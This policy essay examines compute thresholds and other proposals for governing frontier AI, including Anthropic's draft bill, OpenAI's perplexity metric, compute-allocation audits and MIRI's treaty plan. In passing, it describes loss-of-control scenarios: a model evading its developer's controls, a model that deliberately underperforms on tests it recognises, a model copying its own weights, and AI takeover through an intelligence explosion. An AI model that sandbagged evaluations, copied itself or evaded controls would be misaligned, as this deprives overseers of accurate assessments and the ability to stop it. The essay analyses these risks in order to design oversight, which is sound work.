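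Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents disclosed so far had caused harm on that scale. An official who wanted to halt a model after an incident like those would have to show that far greater harm was imminent.

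David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump chose as his AI adviser after the 2024 election, criticized the draft the next day for covering too many companies. In a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces in part, he asked whether 10^25 operations is still the frontier. He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

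On compute alone, Sacks was right to doubt that a threshold of 10^25 operations still identifies frontier models. If the largest training runs used about 10^25 operations in late 2023 and grew at the rate Erben and colleagues cited, they would now use close to 10^27, a hundred times the draft's threshold.

His argument about start-ups was weaker, at least if the draft keeps the limits in the framework that Anthropic published in June. According to Baker Botts, the framework covers a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Most start-ups meet neither test, so the low compute figure matters much less if the bill includes both.

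The spending test would also close a gap in the state laws, which impose only the lighter duties on laboratories with little revenue. Under Anthropic's framework, a laboratory that spent $2 billion a year on AI research would have the full duties even if it had no revenue.

Advocates of stricter AI rules objected to the draft for the opposite reason, arguing that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the words "viscerally angry". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was milder. CNA quotes him as calling the proposal "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. For example, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model directly, while Anthropic's draft would require a court order.

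Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied for the company. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him as saying that the draft translated the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things Anthropic would ultimately like in law. He defended the aim of letting Commerce, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a court to block a model. He also made a concession on state laws, promising to clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate whether a developer can shut down a model. thezvi answered that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so a weak first draft becomes the starting point for bargaining.

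### Amodei's proposal of 30 November

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) asked for considerably more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still considered a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. But he thought developers had to slow down enough to get through the present stage safely, and he set out five principles for a federal law.

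Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, describes the principles in detail. They would apply to companies whose AI is at or near the frontier of capability:

- Developers would assess risks before starting to train a new frontier model and before using it internally, as well as before general release. They would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or authorised outsiders would test and audit models. Officials could block release, training or internal use if the risk to society was unacceptable.
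- Independent evaluators would work inside the company with access close to an employee's.
- Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and a regulator could extend the wait.
- A model that reached a certain level of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security, or officials could stop its training or deployment.

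Amodei would make federal law a minimum that states could exceed in many areas, and would keep companies liable for harm caused by their negligence even if they had followed the rules. His proposal is closer to what critics of the October draft wanted, both in its treatment of states and in the power to intervene. It also depends far less on when a model is released, since three of the five principles expressly govern training or internal use.

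The waiting period is the newest element. A company can immediately use a newly finished model to design training methods for the next one, and each generation may shorten the time to its successor. A compulsory wait would give human researchers time to learn how a model behaves before it influences later models. They could still use it for safety and security research during the wait. The rule depends on how capable a model is and what the company uses it for, not on training compute.

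Anthropic began with a much shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment with its intended behaviour. Smaller research projects continued.

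Olle Häggström, a long-standing critic of the race to build superintelligence, found the 14 days almost laughably short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of recursive self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six of the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's legislative proposal would total 360 to 540. Even those totals overstate the delay, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited. Casar objected to merely slowing the arrival of AI that is too powerful to control and wants to ban it instead, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports.

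### Measuring models by how well they predict

OpenAI had meanwhile suggested a metric that might replace training compute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He published OpenAI's own figures as a first step.

The measure is closely related to the loss that Kaplan and colleagues had plotted against compute in 2020. Someone takes a text the model has not seen, lets the model predict it token by token, and records the probability p that the model gave each time to the token that really came next. Then, for n tokens:

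log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

A perfect predictor would score zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this score, and can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's main test set. Assuming natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2.5, and the model typically gave the right token a probability of 40 percent. Scores on this set are low because the text comes from OpenAI's internal codebase, and code is more predictable than prose.

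Pachocki reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and that "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. He expects further abilities of this kind between 0.68 and 0.7, where the model chooses between roughly two equally likely tokens. He wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor what AI systems do.

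On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea and proposed limits on how far AI models may surpass human capabilities, with a first threshold based on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. They openly justified these limits by the risk of losing control of AI. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards.

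Loss is a more direct measure of capability than compute. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the operations, the model may fall below a compute threshold, but its loss stays the same. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, made this point in a personal capacity. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity, which is calculated from loss, a natural metric for setting limits. Developers also monitor loss during training, so they could stop a run when its loss neared an agreed figure.

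But the measure has serious gaps, several of which Pachocki concedes. Perplexity is measured after pre-training, so it misses much of what developers add later. A model that reasons step by step before answering can be far more capable with no improvement in perplexity. thezvi notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model could do much more. A limit based on perplexity alone would have reflected little of that progress.

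Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, since each company has its own test data and its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 200, but one tokenizer splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. The first developer reports a loss of 0.8 per token and the second 1.0. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested dividing by the number of bytes in the text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 model only because it used OpenAI's tokenizer and had access to OpenAI's test set. Toby Ord was concerned that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

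A regulator would also have to know which score is dangerous. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores. Pachocki can connect 0.76 with mathematics in hindsight, but that doesn't establish what a model scoring 0.7 will be able to do, and the lowest achievable score is unknown. Hooker made much the same complaint in 2024 about the compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. thezvi writes that Anthropic prefers capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative.

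### Auditing what the chips are doing

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, would return to compute but count it differently. A training threshold counts the operations used to train one model. Dean and Larsen would track how a company divides all its computing power among different activities, whichever models it is training or running.

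Each company would keep a database of its computing work, measured in chip-hours and adjusted for differences in chip speed. Each entry would record the type of work, who ran it, and the chips, model and data used. The company would sort the entries into research that makes models more capable and everything else, such as serving customers, safety research and running safeguards. It would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them against the records.

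The second step is to limit the share of compute that goes to capability research. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company cuts this share from 66 percent to 20 percent and raises the share for serving customers to 51 percent. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process of AI improving AI, by a year. They don't expect the cap to be enough to prevent AI from taking over, so they would use the year to set up a more durable system.

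Limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to capability research doesn't limit the amount. Cutting the share from 66 to 15 percent initially reduces the research's compute by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute grows about 4.1-fold a year, as Kumar and Manning estimate for the world's AI compute, the research would have as much compute as before after roughly 13 months. That would still be far less than it would have had without the cap, but the cap would have to keep tightening to hold the amount constant.

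Cheating is another difficulty. Dean and Larsen argue that a determined company could defeat their basic auditing method. With extra measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means percentage points, a company that reported 15 percent might be using 21. Companies would also dispute what counts as capability research, since work on making a model follow instructions may make it both safer and more useful.

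These audits could support other rules besides a cap. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any restriction on AI research needs them, including restrictions that don't mention compute, because a company could otherwise break the rule on chips that nobody was monitoring. During Amodei's 14- or 90-day waiting period, for example, an evaluator would have to know what the company's chips were running to confirm that a new model wasn't helping to design its successor.

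Dean and Larsen's plan is almost useless against ordinary misuse. It wouldn't reveal whether a small open model could help someone make a pathogen, and a company could publish a clean audit even if its only dangerous model was already on the internet. Shifting computing power towards customers might even give criminals more of it.

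## Whether the thresholds built capacity to govern AGI-scale systems

Larsen and Dean want AI companies to publish audited accounts of how they use their chips, to help governments slow the development of systems that nobody can control. They suggest that companies first include these accounts in the safety frameworks they already publish under California's SB 53. That law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold from President Biden's order. Their plan for far more dangerous systems would therefore start from a law with a compute threshold.

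A general claim that the thresholds built capacity to govern AGI-scale systems needs four premises:

1. The thresholds cover the companies that would build such systems.
2. The staff, reports, tests and powers that governments acquired for fear of misuse also work when the danger comes from the system itself.
3. These tools will still exist when a company builds an AGI-scale system.
4. Where they fall short, governments can extend them to loss of control and internal use in time.

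The second and fourth premises can partly replace each other, because nobody would need to extend a power that already suited every danger. Nothing can replace the third, because once a president revokes a reporting duty, all that remains is what officials learned and still remember. The claim is also causal, so it fails if governments would have set up the same offices without any threshold.

### The companies a threshold covers

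Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI, said in The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (March 2025) that AI was the first revolutionary technology the Defense Department had basically not funded. Military money had helped pay for nuclear weapons, radar, GPS and the early internet, so officials understood those technologies and had some influence over their direction. They did not, by default, have the same understanding of AI or influence over it.

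The leading companies had already promised to test their models for safety. Biden's order obliged them to share the results, a requirement Buchanan called the closest thing to regulation that the administration did. He said it really applied only to the "top couple labs", which hadn't known it was coming. Some chief executives estimated that complying took a day of employee work. Commerce later proposed quarterly reports that would have taken each company at least 333 hours a year (5,000 hours divided among at most 15 companies), but that rule never took effect.

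Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that many AI companies openly aim to build systems that surpass people at all cognitive tasks. A threshold of 10^26 operations is most likely to cover the American companies among them with the largest training runs, so the first premise looks sound for those companies.

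The case that the thresholds built capacity to govern AGI-scale systems is weaker for foreign companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A Chinese laboratory that does no business in California or New York probably has no duties under those states' laws, and it has duties under the EU's AI Act only if it puts its model on the European market. DeepSeek-V3 was also below both the American and the European threshold.

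Officials also didn't need a threshold to find OpenAI or Anthropic. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional, thought compute thresholds were fine for the "contingent and transitory need" of getting four well-known companies to talk to the government, but probably ineffective for anything more robust. The threshold did require companies to answer. That requirement matters most when a company would rather stay silent, and by Buchanan's account the companies were eager to tell the White House that powerful systems were coming soon.

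### What the thresholds produced

Governments have acquired several kinds of capacity since 2023, and compute thresholds explain only some of them.

| Capacity | Where it came from | Part played by a compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's 2024 survey of developers | Biden's order, under the Defense Production Act | Set which models and clusters companies had to report |
| US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | The Commerce Department, carrying out the same order | None in its testing agreements, which were voluntary |
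| Safety work of the European AI Office | The AI Act | Decides which developers must notify the office and reduce risks |
| New York's office for frontier developers | The RAISE Act | Decides, together with revenue, who registers and pays |
| Legal rules for counting training compute | The AI Act, the state laws and Commerce's 2024 proposal | The reason for having such rules |
| Classified tests of hacking ability | Trump's order of June 2026 | None |

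The AI Safety Institute is the best-known American example. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, created it as part of carrying out Biden's order, according to The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*. Buchanan said the institute was "purely voluntary" and that the White House wanted it to bring AI expertise into government and build relationships with companies. It signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and, he said, Elon Musk's xAI.

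The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after their release. They did not require anyone to publish the results, and they left out some frontier developers, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The agreements were also voluntary, and a company with an alarming model has more reason than most to decline one.

The institute's work didn't depend legally on the threshold. When President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, he ended the reporting duties but kept the institute, which his administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is harder to tell whether companies would have signed the agreements without the order. They already had to give Commerce the results of their own tests, so letting officials run more tests may have seemed a small step.

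Thresholds give officials questions to ask, but officials still need people who understand the answers. In 2023, charitable money paid for some of them. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reports that Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Luke Muehlhauser worked, paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits cover such salaries. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, and hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary.

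The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is more useful to the office that applies it. Because of the threshold, the AI Office receives notifications about the largest models, often before training is complete, and can identify the developers whose security and risk assessments it should examine. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to dangerous models that the threshold misses. The AI Office would exist without the threshold, since it also supervises smaller general-purpose models and checks compliance with copyright duties. The clearest case of a threshold creating an institution is in New York, where large frontier developers will pay for the office that keeps a register of them.

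Lawmakers also had to decide what counts as training compute. There was no agreed standard, and most estimates covered only the final pre-training run, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. The laws use broader totals, but these still differ. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to generate private training data for it. The European total is 1.1 × 10^26. California's definition doesn't mention generated data, so the developer could argue that the model is below 10^26 there.

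### Tools made for misuse

A notice that a company plans a very large training run is useful whatever the danger, but the usefulness of a test depends more on the danger. When officials test whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, they assume that the model is doing its best. This is reasonable because a criminal would also try to get the best out of it. But a model that works against its operators might recognise the test and do badly on purpose, as Heim and Koessler warned. Skill at drawing out a model's abilities is still relevant, but testers would need other methods to detect this kind of deception.

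Security against theft also carries over only partly to governing AGI-scale systems. In October 2024, Biden signed a national security memorandum telling AI companies that the government wanted to help them protect their systems. Buchanan was worried about foreign hackers and about employees who discussed valuable techniques at parties in San Francisco. Strict limits on copying the weights would help against a spy and against a model trying to copy itself. But a model that already writes code inside the company has legitimate access to parts of its network, as a disloyal employee would.

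Courts may be able to consider training compute in cases involving misuse or loss of control, even where no statute sets a threshold. An article from the Institute for Law & AI suggests that a large training run could count as evidence that the developer should have foreseen harm. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, which is a serious drawback if the harm comes from a system nobody can stop.

The institute's remit was broader than misuse. Buchanan listed cyber risks, biological risks and AI accidents, and the last could include a model that its developer can't control. Legal powers have been less adaptable. The four senators' 2024 licensing plan was limited to four named threats, and Trump's 2026 tests measure only hacking. The second premise therefore holds well for information, partly for tests and security, and poorly for legal powers written for a particular kind of attacker.

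### Whether the tools last

In April 2024, two researchers at the think tank RAND warned that a new president could overturn Biden's order and recommended that Congress consider more permanent laws. Senator Ted Cruz quoted the warning that September in a hostile letter to RAND from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), where he was the senior Republican. Trump revoked the order four months later.

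Bad timing limited what the federal government could learn from the threshold. The reporting requirement was in force when hardly any models were above 10^26 operations, and it ended as the first ones were crossing that line. The Commerce Department may still have learned something from the plans that companies also had to report.

The Trump administration returned to the subject because of models' visible hacking ability, more than a year after the federal compute threshold had gone. In May 2026, Fortune's *Trump’s AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era policies* reported that the White House, which had criticised Biden's AI safety efforts as burdensome, was close to adopting many of them. The advocacy group Encode notes that officials were then meeting technology companies about Anthropic's Mythos and other models that might pose a dire threat to cybersecurity. Kevin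 Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said that future models might have to be proven safe before release, like a new drug.

Trump's June order then gave NIST only a modest role. In the Congressional Research Service's list of tasks, the National Security Agency leads the work on classified tests, and NIST is not among the agencies named for it, though it is among those developing a voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models. An intelligence agency is a natural choice for classified work on hacking, and CAISI may help informally, but the federal government still put a different body in charge of measuring a dangerous ability in new models. The order also expands the hiring of cybersecurity specialists, who may know little about models that deceive their developers.

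The third premise has therefore failed for the federal reporting duty and held so far for the European and state statutes. Whether it keeps holding depends partly on how long the tools have to last. Buchanan expected systems close to AGI within a few years, quite likely during Trump's presidency, which ends in January 2029. If they arrive by then, Illinois's annual audits, which begin in January 2028, will have been running for about a year at most.

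### Compute thresholds in proposals for AGI

The fourth premise is formally true, since the state laws already require large developers to assess risks from internal use, and bills such as the FRONTIER Act would go further. Larsen and Dean show how these laws might serve a purpose their drafters hardly discussed. Companies might publish accounts of their computing power, perhaps every two weeks, at first through their SB 53 frameworks. Larsen and Dean want to move the accounts as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. California's maximum penalty of $1 million wouldn't deter a company with a strong reason to misreport.

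Several authors have proposed international agreements explicitly to prevent AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the thresholds in national laws set a precedent for these proposals, although the proposed thresholds are generally lower. Trager and others suggest 10^24 operations, and the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10^25.

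The precedent can't have mattered much at first. Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed a draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* the month after Biden signed his order. They took principles from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and an earlier draft AI treaty, and said openly that they wanted to end a race to "godlike AI".

Scher and colleagues at MIRI set out a detailed plan in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ban would begin at a hundredth of the American threshold and a tenth of the European one, and would rule out another model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds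 because nobody knows how much training would make a system dangerous, and because they think a threshold set too high would be a far worse mistake than one set too low.

Existing laws mostly rely on developers to report honestly. That may be good enough when crossing a threshold only leads to paperwork. A worldwide ban gives governments and companies a much stronger reason to cheat, so most of MIRI's plan concerns verification. The coalition would locate existing chips through supply records, power consumption, whistleblowers and spying, and would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the sites where the chips run.

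Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. This limit fits the two thresholds quite well. At the speed Meta achieved with its chips, a small group with 16 of them could secretly reach the lower threshold of 10^22 operations in 18 days, but would need about five years to reach the banned level of 10^24.

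A cap on training compute would also weaken as methods improved. If efficiency triples every year, a developer needs a little over four years to do with 10^24 operations what once took 10^26, or two years if efficiency improves tenfold annually. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods and enforce this partly through interviews and whistleblowers. No threshold law has attempted anything similar. Scher and colleagues also suggest sanctions against countries that stay outside the agreement and, if needed, action to disrupt the development of superintelligence.

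Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, also wants to prevent AGI and superintelligence while still allowing useful AI tools. He posted the first version of the essay two weeks after Biden's order and revised it in March 2025. On the essay's website, he proposes a hard cap on the computation that goes into a neural network and a limit on how fast an AI system can run. The speed limit would cover the extra capability from inference, which a training threshold doesn't count.

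Aguirre also counts computation more strictly. His Keep the Future Human appendix includes the computation used to produce a model's training data. If another model produced that data, he adds the computation behind that model, continuing back until a human has made a significant change. A distilled model's total would therefore include its teacher's, which the European Commission leaves out.

These proposals could use a unit of measurement from existing laws and draw on some official experience of applying it, but they would also need registers of chips, inspectors, limits on research and a power to stop training. The closest earlier design to MIRI's inspections is Shavit's 2023 scheme for checking chips and training records, which no legislature has adopted. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet, and they describe stages by which governments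 could work towards it.

### What the White House had in mind

Buchanan's interview is directly relevant to the claim that officials quietly prepared for AGI-scale systems while talking about misuse. He said the White House had been "building a foundation" for something that would arrive after Biden left office. It created institutions such as the AI Safety Institute to help the next administration manage the technology, whoever won. He saw no inconsistency between expecting powerful systems soon and having no detailed plan for 2027 or 2028.

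At least one senior official, Buchanan, wanted the government to prepare for systems close to AGI. He spoke at length about hacking, espionage, Chinese military power and lost jobs, and someone who expects AGI can reasonably worry most about how people will use it. Biden's order also explicitly listed the evasion of human control. Buchanan's interest in AGI therefore doesn't show that he cited misuse to hide a fear of losing control. He was speaking about six weeks after the Biden administration ended, when a former official has some reason to describe modest measures as a foundation.

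In 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, through its fellows and its grants to think tanks, was pushing Washington to focus on long-term threats to human survival. Fortune (2023) summarised this as "covertly wielding influence". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress wouldn't notice the conflicts of interest and said, "It's all kind of hidden." Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, expected licensing to entrench a few companies with ties to Open Philanthropy.

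The organisations disputed this. Zwetsloot said Horizon did not screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk or send them to particular congressional offices. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity. An Open Philanthropy spokesman argued that the proposed rules would burden companies like OpenAI and Anthropic and so help smaller rivals. The network also didn't agree on everything. Anthropic's Jack Clark, for example, had publicly opposed licensing.

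These critics thought the network talked about extinction too much and that the funding ties were hidden. They weren't claiming that anyone hid a fear of extinction behind warnings about bioweapons.

The best evidence of secrecy is an April 2023 email from Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND. He sent several people a licensing proposal and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked them to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said this was because the proposal wasn't final. That may be true, but many congressional staff had by then read a plan that the public couldn't see.

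RAND also helped with Biden's executive order. Its president, Jason Matheny, told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" an executive action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Cruz's letter cites a later Politico report that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, especially for the section containing the reporting duties. A RAND spokesperson, Hiday, described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Hiday also said RAND existed to research critical topics and share its findings, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023).

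Cruz says the order contains all six recommendations that Alstott made in congressional testimony, and presents this as proof of undue influence. It may be, but the testimony was public and came six weeks before the order, so the ideas were public even if RAND's part in the drafting wasn't. Buchanan and Matheny also both had ties to a Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy largely funded. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* cautions that this doesn't mean the think tank or its donors dictated their opinions.

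### Misuse or candour

An adviser in 2023 who feared losing control of AGI-scale systems more than she feared biological weapons would still have had some good reasons to talk about the weapons.

Talk of AGI can start a race. Ezra Klein remarked in the Buchanan interview that almost everyone in American policy seemed to agree that the United States must get to AGI before China. An official who announces that AGI is near also suggests that there is a prize to win, which a warning about pathogens doesn't do. This is an argument only against advertising AGI's power, and a warning that nobody could control the system ought to make the prize less attractive. But it's hard to explain how a system could escape human control without making it sound powerful.

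She might also have lost influence by being frank. Venkatasubramanian called concern about cataclysmic AI "speculative science fiction", and The Daily Beast criticised Paul Christiano's move to the AI Safety Institute because he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at 50 percent. According to a commenter in the online discussion *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon fellowship and EA*, Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, wrote that many organisations in effective altruism, the philanthropic movement close to Open Philanthropy, did not want to fund public advocacy for a pause because it could jeopardise their influence. The account is second-hand and concerns campaign funding rather than compute thresholds, but it describes the same trade-off.

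The argument for candour is that legislators write powers for the dangers they have heard about, as Mitt Romney's plan illustrates. In September 2023, Alstott testified to a Senate panel about existential risks from AI, especially in connection with biosecurity. Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Seven months later, Romney and three colleagues proposed licences that examiners could refuse only over four kinds of weapon or attack. Alstott had been open about his worry for human survival, but biology was the example that Romney could turn into a law. An adviser who wants a power to stop an uncontrollable model probably has to ask for it explicitly.

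Candour about the danger might also build trust, but it would not have removed the suspicion about RAND's influence. In December 2023, the House Science Committee questioned how research from groups like RAND might influence NIST's work on AI safety, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023). Such suspicion can hurt an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation and a reputation for technical competence. Most of it came from RAND's funding and its part in the drafting, so the White House could have helped by saying who had written what.

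It is less clear that candour would have made the order harder to attack. Cruz complained of "amorphous" harms and described AI regulation as a chance to spy on Americans and restrict their speech. He based his case against the order on the administration's record on disinformation and did not answer the worry about bioweapons, so arguing from misuse did little to protect the order from his criticism. Arguing from loss of control would probably have done no more. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that conferences like it were often too self-conscious and risk-averse about technology, an objection that applies to almost any safety argument.

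Scher and colleagues, by contrast, say that their main reason for wanting a halt is the danger of AI taking over, and add that a halt would also help against misuse, mass unemployment and international instability. People who don't share their main fear can then support the plan for other reasons, and nobody has to guess at the authors' motives. No government has yet taken up the plan, while the misuse argument has helped to produce several laws.
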